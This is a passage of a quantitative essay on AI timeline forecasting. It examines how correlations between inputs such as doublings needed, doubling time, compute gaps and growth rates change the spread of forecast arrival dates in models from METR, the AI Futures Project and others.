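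A range for the required horizon that runs from a month to over a thousand years becomes a range of only a factor of 2.5 in the number of doublings, N, because N depends on the logarithm of the horizon. For the same reason, a lognormal horizon gives a normally distributed N. A modeller who correlates the log of the required horizon with the log of the doubling time, D, therefore sets the correlation between N and ln D, not between ln N and ln D. The two correlations are close unless N is very uncertain.

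The newer *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the same form to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

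Changing the measure also changes the size of the covariance term, which is proportional to σ₁. The forecasters consider the required uplift much less uncertain than the required time horizon. The full version of their model implies a required uplift of 32 instead of 20, but that adds only 0.7 doublings, or about three and a half months. The present uplift is more uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's results, as something like a lower bound, while an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic averaged 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives an arrival time of 44 months, and an uplift of 4 gives 13 months.

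### A compute gap divided by growth

The second common form measures progress by effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose a model needs G more powers of ten of effective compute, and effective compute grows by g powers of ten a year. Then:

T = G / g

Dividing the gap by growth reverses the sign of the covariance term, as it did for the court's waiting time. The term becomes −2ρσ₁σ₂, where σ₁ is for the gap and σ₂ is for growth. Suppose both are lognormal, with a median gap of 4 powers of ten and σ₁ = 0.5, and median growth of 1 power of ten a year and σ₂ = 0.3. The median arrival time is then 4 years at every correlation.

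| Log correlation (ρ) | Covariance term | Log standard deviation of T | 80% range (years) | Chance of arrival within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.15 | 0.70 | 1.6 to 9.8 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.9 to 8.4 | 12% |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.44 | 2.3 to 7.0 | 6% |

The two forms can describe the same process. If effective compute grows by one power of ten a year, it covers a distance of four powers of ten in 4 years. That growth rate is also a doubling time of 3.6 months, and the distance is 13.3 doublings, which multiply to the same 48 months. Because doubling time is inversely proportional to growth rate, its correlation with distance has the opposite sign. Someone who believes that AI will progress slowly if it has far to go should enter a positive correlation between distance and doubling time, but a negative one between distance and growth rate. Moving a correlation from one form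 to the other without changing its sign would make it narrow the output distribution instead of widening it.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is close to the second form, although its equations look more complicated. In this model the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the log of effective compute. The gap to 99% automation is:

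(ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(f/(1 − f))) × (1/v)

1/v sets how much additional effective compute each further step of automation takes. In the note, f is between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, and 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. The midpoints give an effective compute gap of 14.6 in natural logs, or 6.3 orders of magnitude. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the gap closes in 5.7 years, in late 2031. The full simulation has a median in 2032, so this simple calculation comes close to reproducing it.

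METR's simulation draws its parameters independently, with one accidental exception. The exponents α and ζ control how much labour and compute, respectively, contribute to research. The program draws the sum of the exponents and labour's share of that sum, then calculates α and ζ from these. A larger share raises α and lowers ζ. If the triangular distributions for the sum and the share are symmetric, the correlation between α and ζ is about −0.65. As in the fatigue model, the correlation results from how the parameters are defined.

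Some models add several distances before dividing by speed. The second method in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast starts when AI saturates RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds seven gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. Each gap is measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate, and the method allows for AI speeding up that progress. The simulation draws the gap sizes with a positive correlation because the forecasters expect the gaps' difficulties to be related.

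The correlation matters most for short totals, because a short total requires all seven gaps to be short, while one very long gap is enough to make the total long. With Lifland's estimates, the sum of the seven 10th percentiles is 6.3 months and the sum of the 90th percentiles is 295 months. Perfect positive dependence would make these the 10th and 90th percentiles of the total. Under independence, the chance of a total below 6.3 months is at most about 2%, because each gap would have to be shorter than 6.3 months.

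### Growth from spending, hardware and algorithms

Effective compute is the product of the money spent on a training run, the computing power each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms, so its growth in powers of ten is the sum of theirs. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson describes how the earlier Bio Anchors forecast compared this growth with the computing power a human-level AI would need. Bio Anchors treated algorithmic progress and hardware improvement as steady exponential trends.

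Let a, b and c be the yearly growth in spending, hardware and algorithms, each in powers of ten. If L₀ is the log of effective compute today, then after t years it is:

L(t) = L₀ + t(a + b + c)

If L₀ is known, the variance is:

Var(L(t)) = t² × (Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(c) + 2Cov(a, b) + 2Cov(a, c) + 2Cov(b, c))

The square of the elapsed time, t², multiplies all three covariances and the variances in the brackets, so doubling the forecasting period quadruples every term. Suppose, for illustration, that spending grows by 0.3 a year with a standard deviation of 0.15, hardware by 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and algorithms by 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

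| Dependence between the growth rates | Standard deviation of L after 1 year | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 between spending and algorithms, otherwise 0 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| Independent | 0.30 | 1.18 | 2.37 |
| 0.5 between every pair | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.05 |

After four years, one standard deviation in effective compute is a factor of 15 if the inputs are independent and a factor of 33 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The covariance between spending and algorithms makes up nearly two thirds of the combined covariance in the last row. Hardware contributes little because its growth rate is the least uncertain.

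L₀ is uncertain too, which adds Var(L₀) and 2t × Cov(L₀, a + b + c) to the variance. The covariance term grows only in proportion to t, so it matters relatively more in short forecasts. The starting point, L₀, may also be getting less certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve.

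The t² comes from drawing one growth rate per trial and keeping it until the end, which makes the correlation between any two years 1. If each year had a fresh, independent growth rate, the variance would grow in proportion to t, and the standard deviation after eight years would be 0.84 instead of 2.37. With a correlation of 0.5 between years, it would be 1.77. Actual growth rates have changed over time, but not independently from year to year. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Fixing growth rates for decades is a larger assumption than the choice of correlation between spending and algorithms, even if the modeller makes it only by default.

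The arrival time has four uncertain inputs once growth is split into three, and so six covariance terms. Positive correlation between two parts of growth makes growth more uncertain and widens the arrival time. Positive correlation between the gap and any part of growth narrows it. Take the gap of 4 powers of ten with σ = 0.5 and the three growth rates above, and approximate the log standard deviation using elasticities:

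| Correlations included | Log standard deviation of T | 80% range (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 1.9 to 8.4 |
| 0.5 between the parts of growth | 0.63 | 1.8 to 8.9 |
| 0.5 between every pair, including the gap | 0.41 | 2.4 to 6.8 |

If all six correlations are real, adding only the first three moves the range in the wrong direction. The terms that include the gap are much larger in this example because the gap is the most uncertain input.

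Davidson's own model represents part of the dependence through a shared input, research spending, instead of a correlation coefficient. Spending rises as human-level AI approaches and drives both hardware and software progress, so the two move together in the simulation. EPA preferred this approach for body weight and food intake. It requires an equation for each influence instead of a coefficient for each pair of variables.

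### When AI speeds up its own development

Both pure forms assume that the pace of progress within a trial does not depend on how far AI has already come, which is false if AI does some of the research. How much this changes the covariance terms depends on how the modeller describes the speed-up.

In Lifland and Jurkovic's second method, the pace rises exponentially with the share of the gap that AI has crossed. If the pace starts at 1 and ends at M, the time to cross the gap is the original quotient multiplied by (1 − 1/M)/ln M. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 40. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in their model, so the overall pace would end at 4.75 times its starting value, roughly halving the crossing time. The low and high ends of the range multiply the original time by 0.77 and 0.31.

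The speed-up is a third factor, which adds two more covariance terms. The elasticity with respect to the gap is still 1, because a gap twice as large takes twice as long at any given M. The forecasters later found that they had not properly allowed for diminishing returns to research. Correcting this in May 2025 moved the median of their first method by 13 months and the median of their second by 8.

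The elasticity does change when the pace depends on the level AI has reached. In their first method, Lifland gave a 45% probability to each successive doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, 45% to every doubling taking the same time, and 10% to each taking 10% more. If the first doubling takes D months and each one takes q times as long as the last, N doublings take:

T = D × (1 − q^N)/(1 − q)

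The elasticity with respect to D is still 1, but the elasticity with respect to N depends on q. The table uses the published medians of 16.3 doublings and 4.5 months and leaves out AI's effect on research and the forecast's smaller adjustments. Its last column is an approximation around those medians.

| Each doubling takes | Years to arrival at the medians | Elasticity with respect to N | Increase in log standard deviation from a correlation of 0.6 |
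|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 3.1 | 0.38 | 13% |
| The same time | 6.1 | 1 | 25% |
| 10% more time | 14.0 | 1.97 | 26% |

When doublings get faster, the later ones add little time. Even infinitely many would take only 45 months, ten times as long as the first. The number of doublings and its correlation with other inputs therefore have little influence on the arrival time. A modeller who is unsure about q should settle it before estimating the correlation ρ, since q changes the central estimate by years and ρ does not change it.

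The uncertainty about q can depend on other inputs. Lifland noted in the May 2025 update that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lower the probability that growth is already faster than exponential. The update replaced the fixed probability with one that rises as the horizon lengthens, a relationship that a single correlation coefficient doesn't describe well.

METR's simpler model has feedback in both directions. Its equation for software efficiency S is:

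S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour and C is compute. As AI automates a larger fraction f of tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 1 − f. With labour and compute fixed and the parameters at the midpoints of their ranges, raising automation from 38% to 99% multiplies research output by 2.4. But β makes successive improvements harder to find, so each tenfold gain in software efficiency makes the next tenfold gain about 4.5 times as hard. Software still improves very fast in the simulation, but more slowly than exponentially.

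In METR's sensitivity analysis, high values of β and of 1/v delay automation the most. METR concludes that automation would arrive after 2036 only if both were high, so their correlation is the first one to check. Both fall in the top tenth of their distributions in 1% of trials if they are independent, and in 3% if they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Tests that vary one parameter at a time can't detect this difference.

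The feedback is now large enough to affect near-term forecasts. After METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% probability in the most aggressive version of their model. In the pure quotient, a constant 1.7-fold speed-up would reduce a median of 4 years to 2.4, and a speed-up that keeps growing would reduce it further.

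Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated trials that matched the 1.7-fold estimate. They were forecasting when an AI would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers. The median date in the remaining trials was February 2027. A simple extrapolation without further acceleration gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. Further automation explains part of the difference, and the remaining trials also tend to start from a higher level of AI research skill. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

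Keeping only the trials that hit the target changes the joint distribution of the inputs as well as their marginals. If two inputs each raise the speed-up and were drawn independently, they will generally be negatively correlated in the remaining trials, because trials where both are high or both are low tend to miss the target. Drawing independently from the new marginals in a second model would lose that correlation.

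### When growth slows or stops

The pure quotient also fails if growth slows over time. Lifland and Jurkovic halve the rate of compute growth from 2029, because investment can't keep rising as fast. In METR's simpler model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and the growth rate then falls gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058.

If all growth in the illustrative quotient halves after four years, arrival times of up to four years don't change, but any time beyond four years doubles.

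| Log correlation (ρ) | 80% range with steady growth | 80% range if growth halves after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6 to 9.8 | 1.6 to 15.6 |
| 0 | 1.9 to 8.4 | 1.9 to 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 to 7.0 | 2.3 to 10.0 |

The median is still 4 years. The slowdown doubles the effect of correlation on the 90th percentile, widening the difference between the top and bottom rows from 2.8 years to 5.6, but doesn't change the early tail. The AI Futures Project likewise attributes the long right tail of its forecasts to slower growth in compute and the research workforce in later years, which spreads late arrivals over more time.

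*Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of older results from Davidson's model, shows a similar shape, with the 20th percentile for human-level AI at 2032, the median at 2043 and the 80th percentile at 2071. Counting from 2022, the median is 2.1 times the 20th percentile and the 80th is 2.3 times the median, which is nearly the symmetry of a lognormal quotient. The symmetry breaks down further out, where the median is 3.0 times the 10th percentile but the 90th percentile, which lies beyond 2100, is at least 3.7 times the median. Although these forecasts are out of date, they show that a formula fitted to the middle of a distribution can miss its late tail.

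A more serious problem arises if growth could approach zero. Lognormal growth is always positive, so it rules out a standstill by assumption. If growth is instead normal, with a mean of 1 power of ten a year and a standard deviation of 0.3, about one trial in 2,500 has no growth and AI never arrives. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that rises to one trial in 44. In both cases growth can come arbitrarily close to zero, and the mean arrival time is infinite even among the trials with positive growth, as it was for the courts whose clearance rates could fall almost to zero.

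The gap can have the same problem. The Bio Anchors report allowed some probability that no amount of computing power would be enough with the algorithms of the time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI never reaches the target, and otherwise the illustrative quotient applies with independent inputs. The chance of arrival within two years falls from 12% to 11% and the median rises from 4.0 to 4.3 years, but the chance of arrival by any given date stays below 90%. The log-space formula then describes only the trials in which AI arrives. Reporting the chance of no arrival separately is better than representing it with a very large log standard deviation.

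Added or subtracted delays are a milder exception. Lifland and Jurkovic's first method adds a median of 4 months for making the AI cheaper and faster, and subtracts 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than they release. Near the medians, with steady doublings, the elasticities of these adjustments are only about 0.05 and −0.02, so their correlations with the main inputs barely affect the centre of the distribution. But their ranges extend to 30 months and 6 months, so either adjustment could be a large part of the total in a trial with a very early arrival.

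### Correlation compared with the shape of one distribution

A critic of the *AI 2027* forecast argued that its lognormal doubling times greatly exaggerate the chance of extremely fast doublings, and therefore of very early arrivals, compared with an inverse Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance. An inverse Gaussian describes how long a randomly fluctuating process with a steady upward drift takes to reach a fixed level, so it is a plausible model for a doubling time.

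The forecast used two such distributions. The objection is weak for the first, which has an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, because the lognormal gives a 1.1% chance of a doubling time below 1.5 months and the inverse Gaussian gives 0.8%. Lifland plotted both curves and found them very similar, and the critic later limited the objection to the forecast's second distribution.

The second is the doubling time once AI has saturated RE-Bench, with an 80% range of 0.5 to 18 months. Its log standard deviation is 1.40, as large as that of the shop's two inputs.

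| Chance that the doubling time is below | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 months | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 months | 10% | 12% |
| 3 months | 50% | 59% |
| 18 months | 90% | 90% |

The critic is right about doubling times of a few days, which are more than twenty times as likely with the lognormal as with the inverse Gaussian. But the inverse Gaussian makes a doubling time below half a month slightly more likely, and its median is 2.1 months instead of 3. Replacing the lognormal with the inverse Gaussian would therefore remove the most absurd trials and make moderately fast progress more common.

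The critic's later argument is stronger. The mean doubling time rises from 5.4 months in the first distribution to 8.0 in the second, while the 10th percentile falls from 2.5 months to 0.5. The forecasters had widened the range to allow for changes in the trend and for differences between sets of tasks. This made progress at the 10th percentile five times as fast, without any evidence that average progress would be faster. The early arrivals come mainly from the width of the distribution, not the choice of a lognormal.

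The first illustrative example makes it possible to compare these choices with the effect of correlation. Each row below changes one thing about it.

| Change to the example | Chance of arrival within 2 years |
|---|---|
| None (independent, median doubling time 5 months, σ₂ = 0.37) | 13% |
| Inverse Gaussian doubling time with the same mean and variance | 13% |
| Log correlation of 0.6 | 18% |
| Median doubling time of 4 months | 22% |
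| Doubling time with σ₂ = 1.40 | 31% |

For a distribution this narrow, correlation matters much more than the choice between lognormal and inverse Gaussian, which makes almost no difference. A modest revision to the median matters even more than a strong correlation, and revisions of this size do happen. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

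Width has the largest effect in the table, and it also changes the effect of correlation. With σ₂ = 1.40, the covariance term at a correlation of 0.6 is nearly four times as large as before, but adding it raises the chance of arrival within two years only from 31% to 34%. Two years is less than half a standard deviation from the median, so widening the distribution further adds little to the probability of arrival before then.

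## Which way the inputs of an AI timeline model move together

AI of a given ability arrives only once, so nobody can measure how a timeline model's inputs correlate across many arrivals. The correlations in the model should instead describe one person's beliefs, specifically how much learning the true value of one input would change that person's estimate of another. Correlations observed across repeated events, such as chip factories expanding in years when AI companies spend more, are evidence for those beliefs.

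Disagreement between forecasters can also make inputs correlated. Suppose one forecaster expects 8 more doublings of 4 months each, and another expects 12 doublings of 6 months each. Both have standard deviations of 2 doublings and 1 month, and neither would revise their estimate of one input on learning the value of the other. If a modeller who trusts them equally pools their draws, the number of doublings and the doubling time have a correlation of 0.5, although each forecaster believes it is zero. To keep that correlation, the modeller has to pick one forecaster in each trial and take both inputs from that person. Averaging the forecasters' distributions for each input and then drawing the inputs independently would lose it.

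### Doublings needed and doubling time

When a model calculates arrival time by multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time, positive correlation between the two widens the forecast. It is hard to establish whether the correlation is positive or negative, partly because the doubling time depends on how it is measured. METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon at 50% reliability doubles every 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 197 days over the whole period since 2019. The estimate for models since 2023 was 165 days before METR revised its set of tasks.

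The time horizon has since become harder to measure directly. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The newest evidence on pace is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports its central finding that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If growth in the time horizon has sped up by the same factor, the horizon now doubles about every 65 days (range 44 to 101). This conversion is rough, because the assessment covers one company and does not measure the time horizon directly.

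Both inputs depend on how well training produces general ability, which is one reason to expect a positive correlation. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland describes planning and correcting mistakes as skills that help with many kinds of long task. If companies are learning to train these skills, the horizon should keep doubling quickly, and AI that passes long tests should also cope with real projects, so fewer doublings would be needed.

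If the recent gains come mainly from a burst of training on coding tasks, the pace should fall and more doublings should be needed. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. So far, the acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against that slowdown.

The correlation could also be negative, if companies can keep up rapid progress on tests that matter less and less. METR notes that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that AI agents do worse on messier ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adds in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the speed-up since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check. A short doubling time would then go with a longer required horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for such a gap. Lifland's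 median required horizon was 6 months for real work but 10 years on an extrapolation of METR's tests, a difference of 4.3 doublings.

The table shows how much the correlation matters if the doubling time is equally likely to be 131 or 197 days and the number of doublings is equally likely to be 10 or 14.

| Values that occur together | Possible arrival times (years) |
|---|---|
| Short doubling time with few doublings, long with many | 3.6 or 7.6 |
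| Short doubling time with many doublings, long with few | 5.0 or 5.4 |
| Any combination (independent) | 3.6, 5.0, 5.4 or 7.6 |

A positive correlation seems slightly more likely, because the doubling time in the formula is an average over the whole period, not the latest measurement. Lifland expects investment, chip production and research staff to grow more slowly within a few years if AI has not automated much by then. Trials with many doublings run further into those slower years. But AI's own contribution to research makes later doublings faster, and METR's assessment suggests that this effect is already large, so the correlation could easily be negative.

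### What a survey of forecasters can settle

Epoch AI analysed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. People who expected them before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, than people who expected them later. Epoch AI illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

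People who think AI is improving quickly may still think it has far to go. Epoch AI explains that a forecaster may expect rapid benchmark gains but a later date for human-level AI, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. It gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

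Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement also fits this explanation. They used the same distribution for the doubling time, but Lifland's median for the required horizon was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. Those medians are 6.3 doublings apart, or 28 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

Another reason the survey can't settle the sign is that it compares the pace of progress with the arrival date, which already depends on the pace. In the earlier illustrative example, the log standard deviations are 0.54 for the number of doublings and 0.37 for the doubling time. If these two inputs are independent, the logs of doubling time and arrival time have a correlation of 0.57. If the logs of the two inputs instead have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the logs of doubling time and arrival time is still 0.21. Forecasters who expect faster progress would therefore tend to give earlier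 dates whether they saw the remaining distance as shorter, unrelated to the pace, or somewhat longer.

A more useful survey would ask each person for the doubling time and the number of doublings separately. To learn about each person's beliefs rather than the disagreement between people, it would also ask how their second answer would change if their first turned out to be wrong. The accuracy of the 2025 forecasts does not help to choose between the two groups either, because the group with later dates did only slightly better and the difference was not statistically significant.

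### Training requirement and algorithmic progress

When a model calculates arrival time as the gap in effective compute divided by the growth rate of effective compute, a negative correlation between the gap and the growth rate widens the forecast. One argument for a negative correlation is that a harder problem means both a larger gap and slower algorithmic progress. This argument is most plausible when the estimate of the compute required comes from outside AI research, for example from a comparison with the human brain.

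The sign reverses if the modeller finds the requirement by extrapolating test results. In the AXRP interview, Lifland describes plotting time horizon against the log of effective compute instead of the date. Suppose AI has been gaining r steps of ability a year while effective compute grew by g powers of ten a year. Each step took g/r powers of ten. If K steps remain, the gap is K × g/r, and dividing it by growth gives:

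T = (K × g/r) / g = K/r

A modeller who decides that algorithms have been improving faster than previously thought also has to raise the compute requirement, because the same gains in ability must have taken more effective compute. The remaining gap and the growth rate of effective compute are therefore positively correlated. Their changes cancel in the forecast, so drawing them independently makes the forecast too wide.

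METR's simpler model, in which 1/v sets the effective compute needed for each step of automation, can show the size of the effect. The model assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold each year. The table gives the 1/v that would fit the same past rise in automation at different growth rates. The calculation leaves out AI's effect on research and later changes in growth.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Years to 99% automation if 1/v stays at 2.85 | 1/v that fits the same history | Years to 99% automation with that 1/v |
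|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.1 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 5-fold | 5.7 | 2.85 | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 4.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

All three values of 1/v lie within METR's range of 1.5 to 4.2. METR says the two key uncertainties behind timelines are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to automation. These uncertainties largely cancel if estimates of both have to fit the same record of automation. They cancel less if growth changes or if later steps take more effective compute than earlier ones.

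### When the data fix only the total

The same problem arises within the growth rate. Suppose the evidence puts the growth of effective compute at 1.0 power of ten a year, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but doesn't show how much comes from computing power and how much from algorithms. The modeller estimates that computing power contributes 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Algorithms must supply the rest, which is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.158. If the total stays the same, adding 0.1 to the estimate for computing power means subtracting 0.1 from the estimate for algorithms, so the two have a correlation of −0.95.

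| Result | Parts drawn jointly | Parts drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of total growth | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 80% range of arrival, gap of exactly 4 powers of ten | 3.8 to 4.3 years | 3.1 to 5.6 years |
| 80% range of arrival, gap with median 4 and σ = 0.5 | 2.1 to 7.6 years | 2.0 to 8.0 years |

Drawing the parts independently makes the standard deviation of growth more than four times too large, because it discards what the modeller knew best, the total. The cause is the same as in the fatigue-crack simulation, where a fitted slope and intercept offset each other. An uncertain gap can hide nearly all of the error, as the last row shows. The modeller can avoid the error by drawing the total and the contribution of computing power, then subtracting to get the contribution of algorithms.

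Past data on total growth narrow the forecast less if one part's growth rate later changes relative to the other's, because the forecast then also depends on how growth was divided between them. If growth in computing power halves while algorithms continue as before, total growth averages 0.8, with a true standard deviation of 0.09. Independent draws give a standard deviation of 0.175, which is still too large, but by a factor of two instead of four.

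The recent acceleration also has to be divided among its causes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy on dramatic acceleration requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for a factor of 1.7, everything else accounts for a factor of about 1.2. If AI accounts for only 1.5, the rest must account for 1.33.

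A model that draws the two factors independently will therefore overstate the uncertainty about the present pace. To forecast later years, it still needs an estimate of how much of the pace comes from each factor, because AI's contribution can be self-reinforcing. Outsiders have only limited ways to check that estimate. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its main conclusions, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

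Fitting to past data can also widen a forecast. In METR's simpler model, AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Suppose the share had been 5% two years earlier and effective compute had grown 13-fold a year since then. A 2026 share of 50% would imply that automation had risen quickly (1/v = 1.7), and a share of 25% that it had risen slowly (1/v = 2.8). The higher share leaves less to automate and also implies that each further step needs less growth in compute. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, 99% automation is 3.1 years away in the first case and 6.2 in the second. Pairing each share with the other's speed gives 5.0 and 3.9 years, so drawing share and speed independently would make this forecast too narrow. METR thinks that testing the model on earlier years is probably not feasible, because there was so little automation before 2025.

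### Spending, hardware and experiments

Growth in spending and hardware supply usually have common causes, and this positive correlation widens the forecast. Expected profits from AI lead companies to buy more chips and lead manufacturers to build more factories, and Lifland expects growth in both investment and chip output to slow at about the same time.

In the short run, the correlation between spending and computing power per dollar may be negative, because chip factories take years to build. If companies suddenly spend more while the number of chips is nearly fixed, prices rise and each dollar buys less computing power. A model that multiplies spending by computing power per dollar needs this negative correlation for the next year or two, even if a positive one is right for the next decade. With the illustrative standard deviations from before (0.15 for spending, 0.05 for hardware and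 0.25 for algorithms), a correlation of 0.5 between spending and hardware raises the standard deviation of total growth by only about 4%, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it by about as much.

Some models might instead limit computing power to the lower of what companies can afford and what factories can supply. Suppose each limit allows average growth of 0.4 powers of ten a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the two are jointly normal. Average growth is then 0.32 if the limits are independent. It rises to 0.34 if their correlation is 0.5, because shortages of money and factory capacity are then more likely to coincide. Assuming independence would therefore delay the forecast slightly as well as narrow it.

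The link between computing power and algorithmic progress is more important. Companies with more computing power can test ideas with more or larger experiments. In METR's equation, research output is proportional to computing power raised to the power ζ, which is 0.69 at the midpoints of the published ranges. Doubling computing power therefore multiplies research output by 1.6. If computing power grows by an extra 0.1 powers of ten a year, software efficiency eventually grows by about another 0.11 a year, even without more automation. An error in forecasting computing power then affects effective compute about twice as much as it would through computing power alone.

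Training compute and algorithmic progress can also be negatively correlated within one company's budget. Chips that run experiments can't be used for the main training run at the same time, so a company with a fixed supply may get better algorithms but train a smaller model. Over several years, though, the uncertainty that matters is how fast the whole supply of chips will grow, and that is more likely to make the correlation positive.

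This positive correlation can coexist with the negative one from fitting. A modeller may know the past total but not how it splits between computing power and algorithms, and also believe that a future surplus of chips would speed up research. In that case, past and future rates need separate inputs, because a single correlation between computing power and algorithms would have to represent two relationships with opposite signs.

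### Coding automation and the stage after it

Many forecasts add the time until AI can do all coding to the time from then until it surpasses people at nearly everything. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the lengths of these two periods are quite correlated, because both depend on how much ability a given amount of computing power and algorithmic progress produces. If coding is automated within a year, it took relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, so the next stage probably needs less too.

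Because the model adds the two periods, positive correlation widens the forecast of the final date. If the first period has a standard deviation of three years and the second has one of one year, a correlation of 0.6 raises the standard deviation of the total from 3.2 to 3.7 years. A first period that ends late could instead lead to a shorter second one, because automated researchers would have more accumulated computing power to use. That argument is reasonable for very late dates, but the shared uncertainty seems more important for arrivals in the next several years.

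### How two published models draw their inputs

METR's simpler model draws its parameters independently, apart from the two research exponents. It uses a single path for computing power and a single path for human labour, rather than a range of each. Research output depends on computing power in the model, but this can't widen the spread of results because every trial uses the same computing power path.

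The dependence between inputs that this model omits can widen or narrow its forecast. Linking the present share of automation to 1/v would probably widen it, as in the example with a share of 5% two years earlier. Holding the growth in software efficiency fixed at fivefold looks like a more serious omission, since METR considers this rate highly uncertain. But if 1/v were estimated from the same history as that rate, varying both would change the arrival date very little. METR describes the parameter values as educated guesses drawn partly from other timeline models, so it is unclear how far the history already constrains them.

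Lifland and Jurkovic correlate the seven gaps in their second method. For the method that extends the time horizon, they list separate distributions for the required horizon and the doubling time but mention no correlation. The first of the seven gaps also depends on a required horizon and a doubling time, so the question about doublings arises in both methods.

The positive correlation between the gaps is easier to justify than a correlation of either sign between the required horizon and the doubling time. If AI has trouble with large codebases, it will probably also have trouble with several interacting projects. There is no equally direct reason to link the length of task that AI must master to how quickly it improves on METR's tests.

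### Which way independence errs

The direction of the error depends on both the form of the model and where its inputs come from. The confidence levels in the table are judgements based on the arguments for each sign.

| Model form | Effect of assuming independence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed × doubling time | Probably slightly too narrow | Low |
| Compute gap ÷ growth, with the gap extrapolated from test results | Too wide | Fairly high |
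| Compute gap ÷ growth, with the gap from an outside comparison such as the brain | Probably too narrow | Low |
| Growth built from parts whose recent total is well known | Too wide for the next few years | High |
| Growth built from parts many years ahead | Probably too narrow | Moderate |
| Successive stages or gaps added together | Too narrow | Fairly high |

We can be most confident in a correlation that follows from arithmetic, as when two parts must add up to a measured total. The least certain correlations are those that depend on whether the difficulty of building AI affects both how much progress is still needed and how fast it happens, because there is only one AI industry to observe and people disagree about what its tests measure.

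For a model based on doublings, trying both a positive and a negative correlation is more informative than choosing one. In the earlier example with 10 doublings of 5 months, the chance of arrival within two years is 13% if the inputs are independent, 9% if their log correlation is −0.3 and 16% if it is +0.3.
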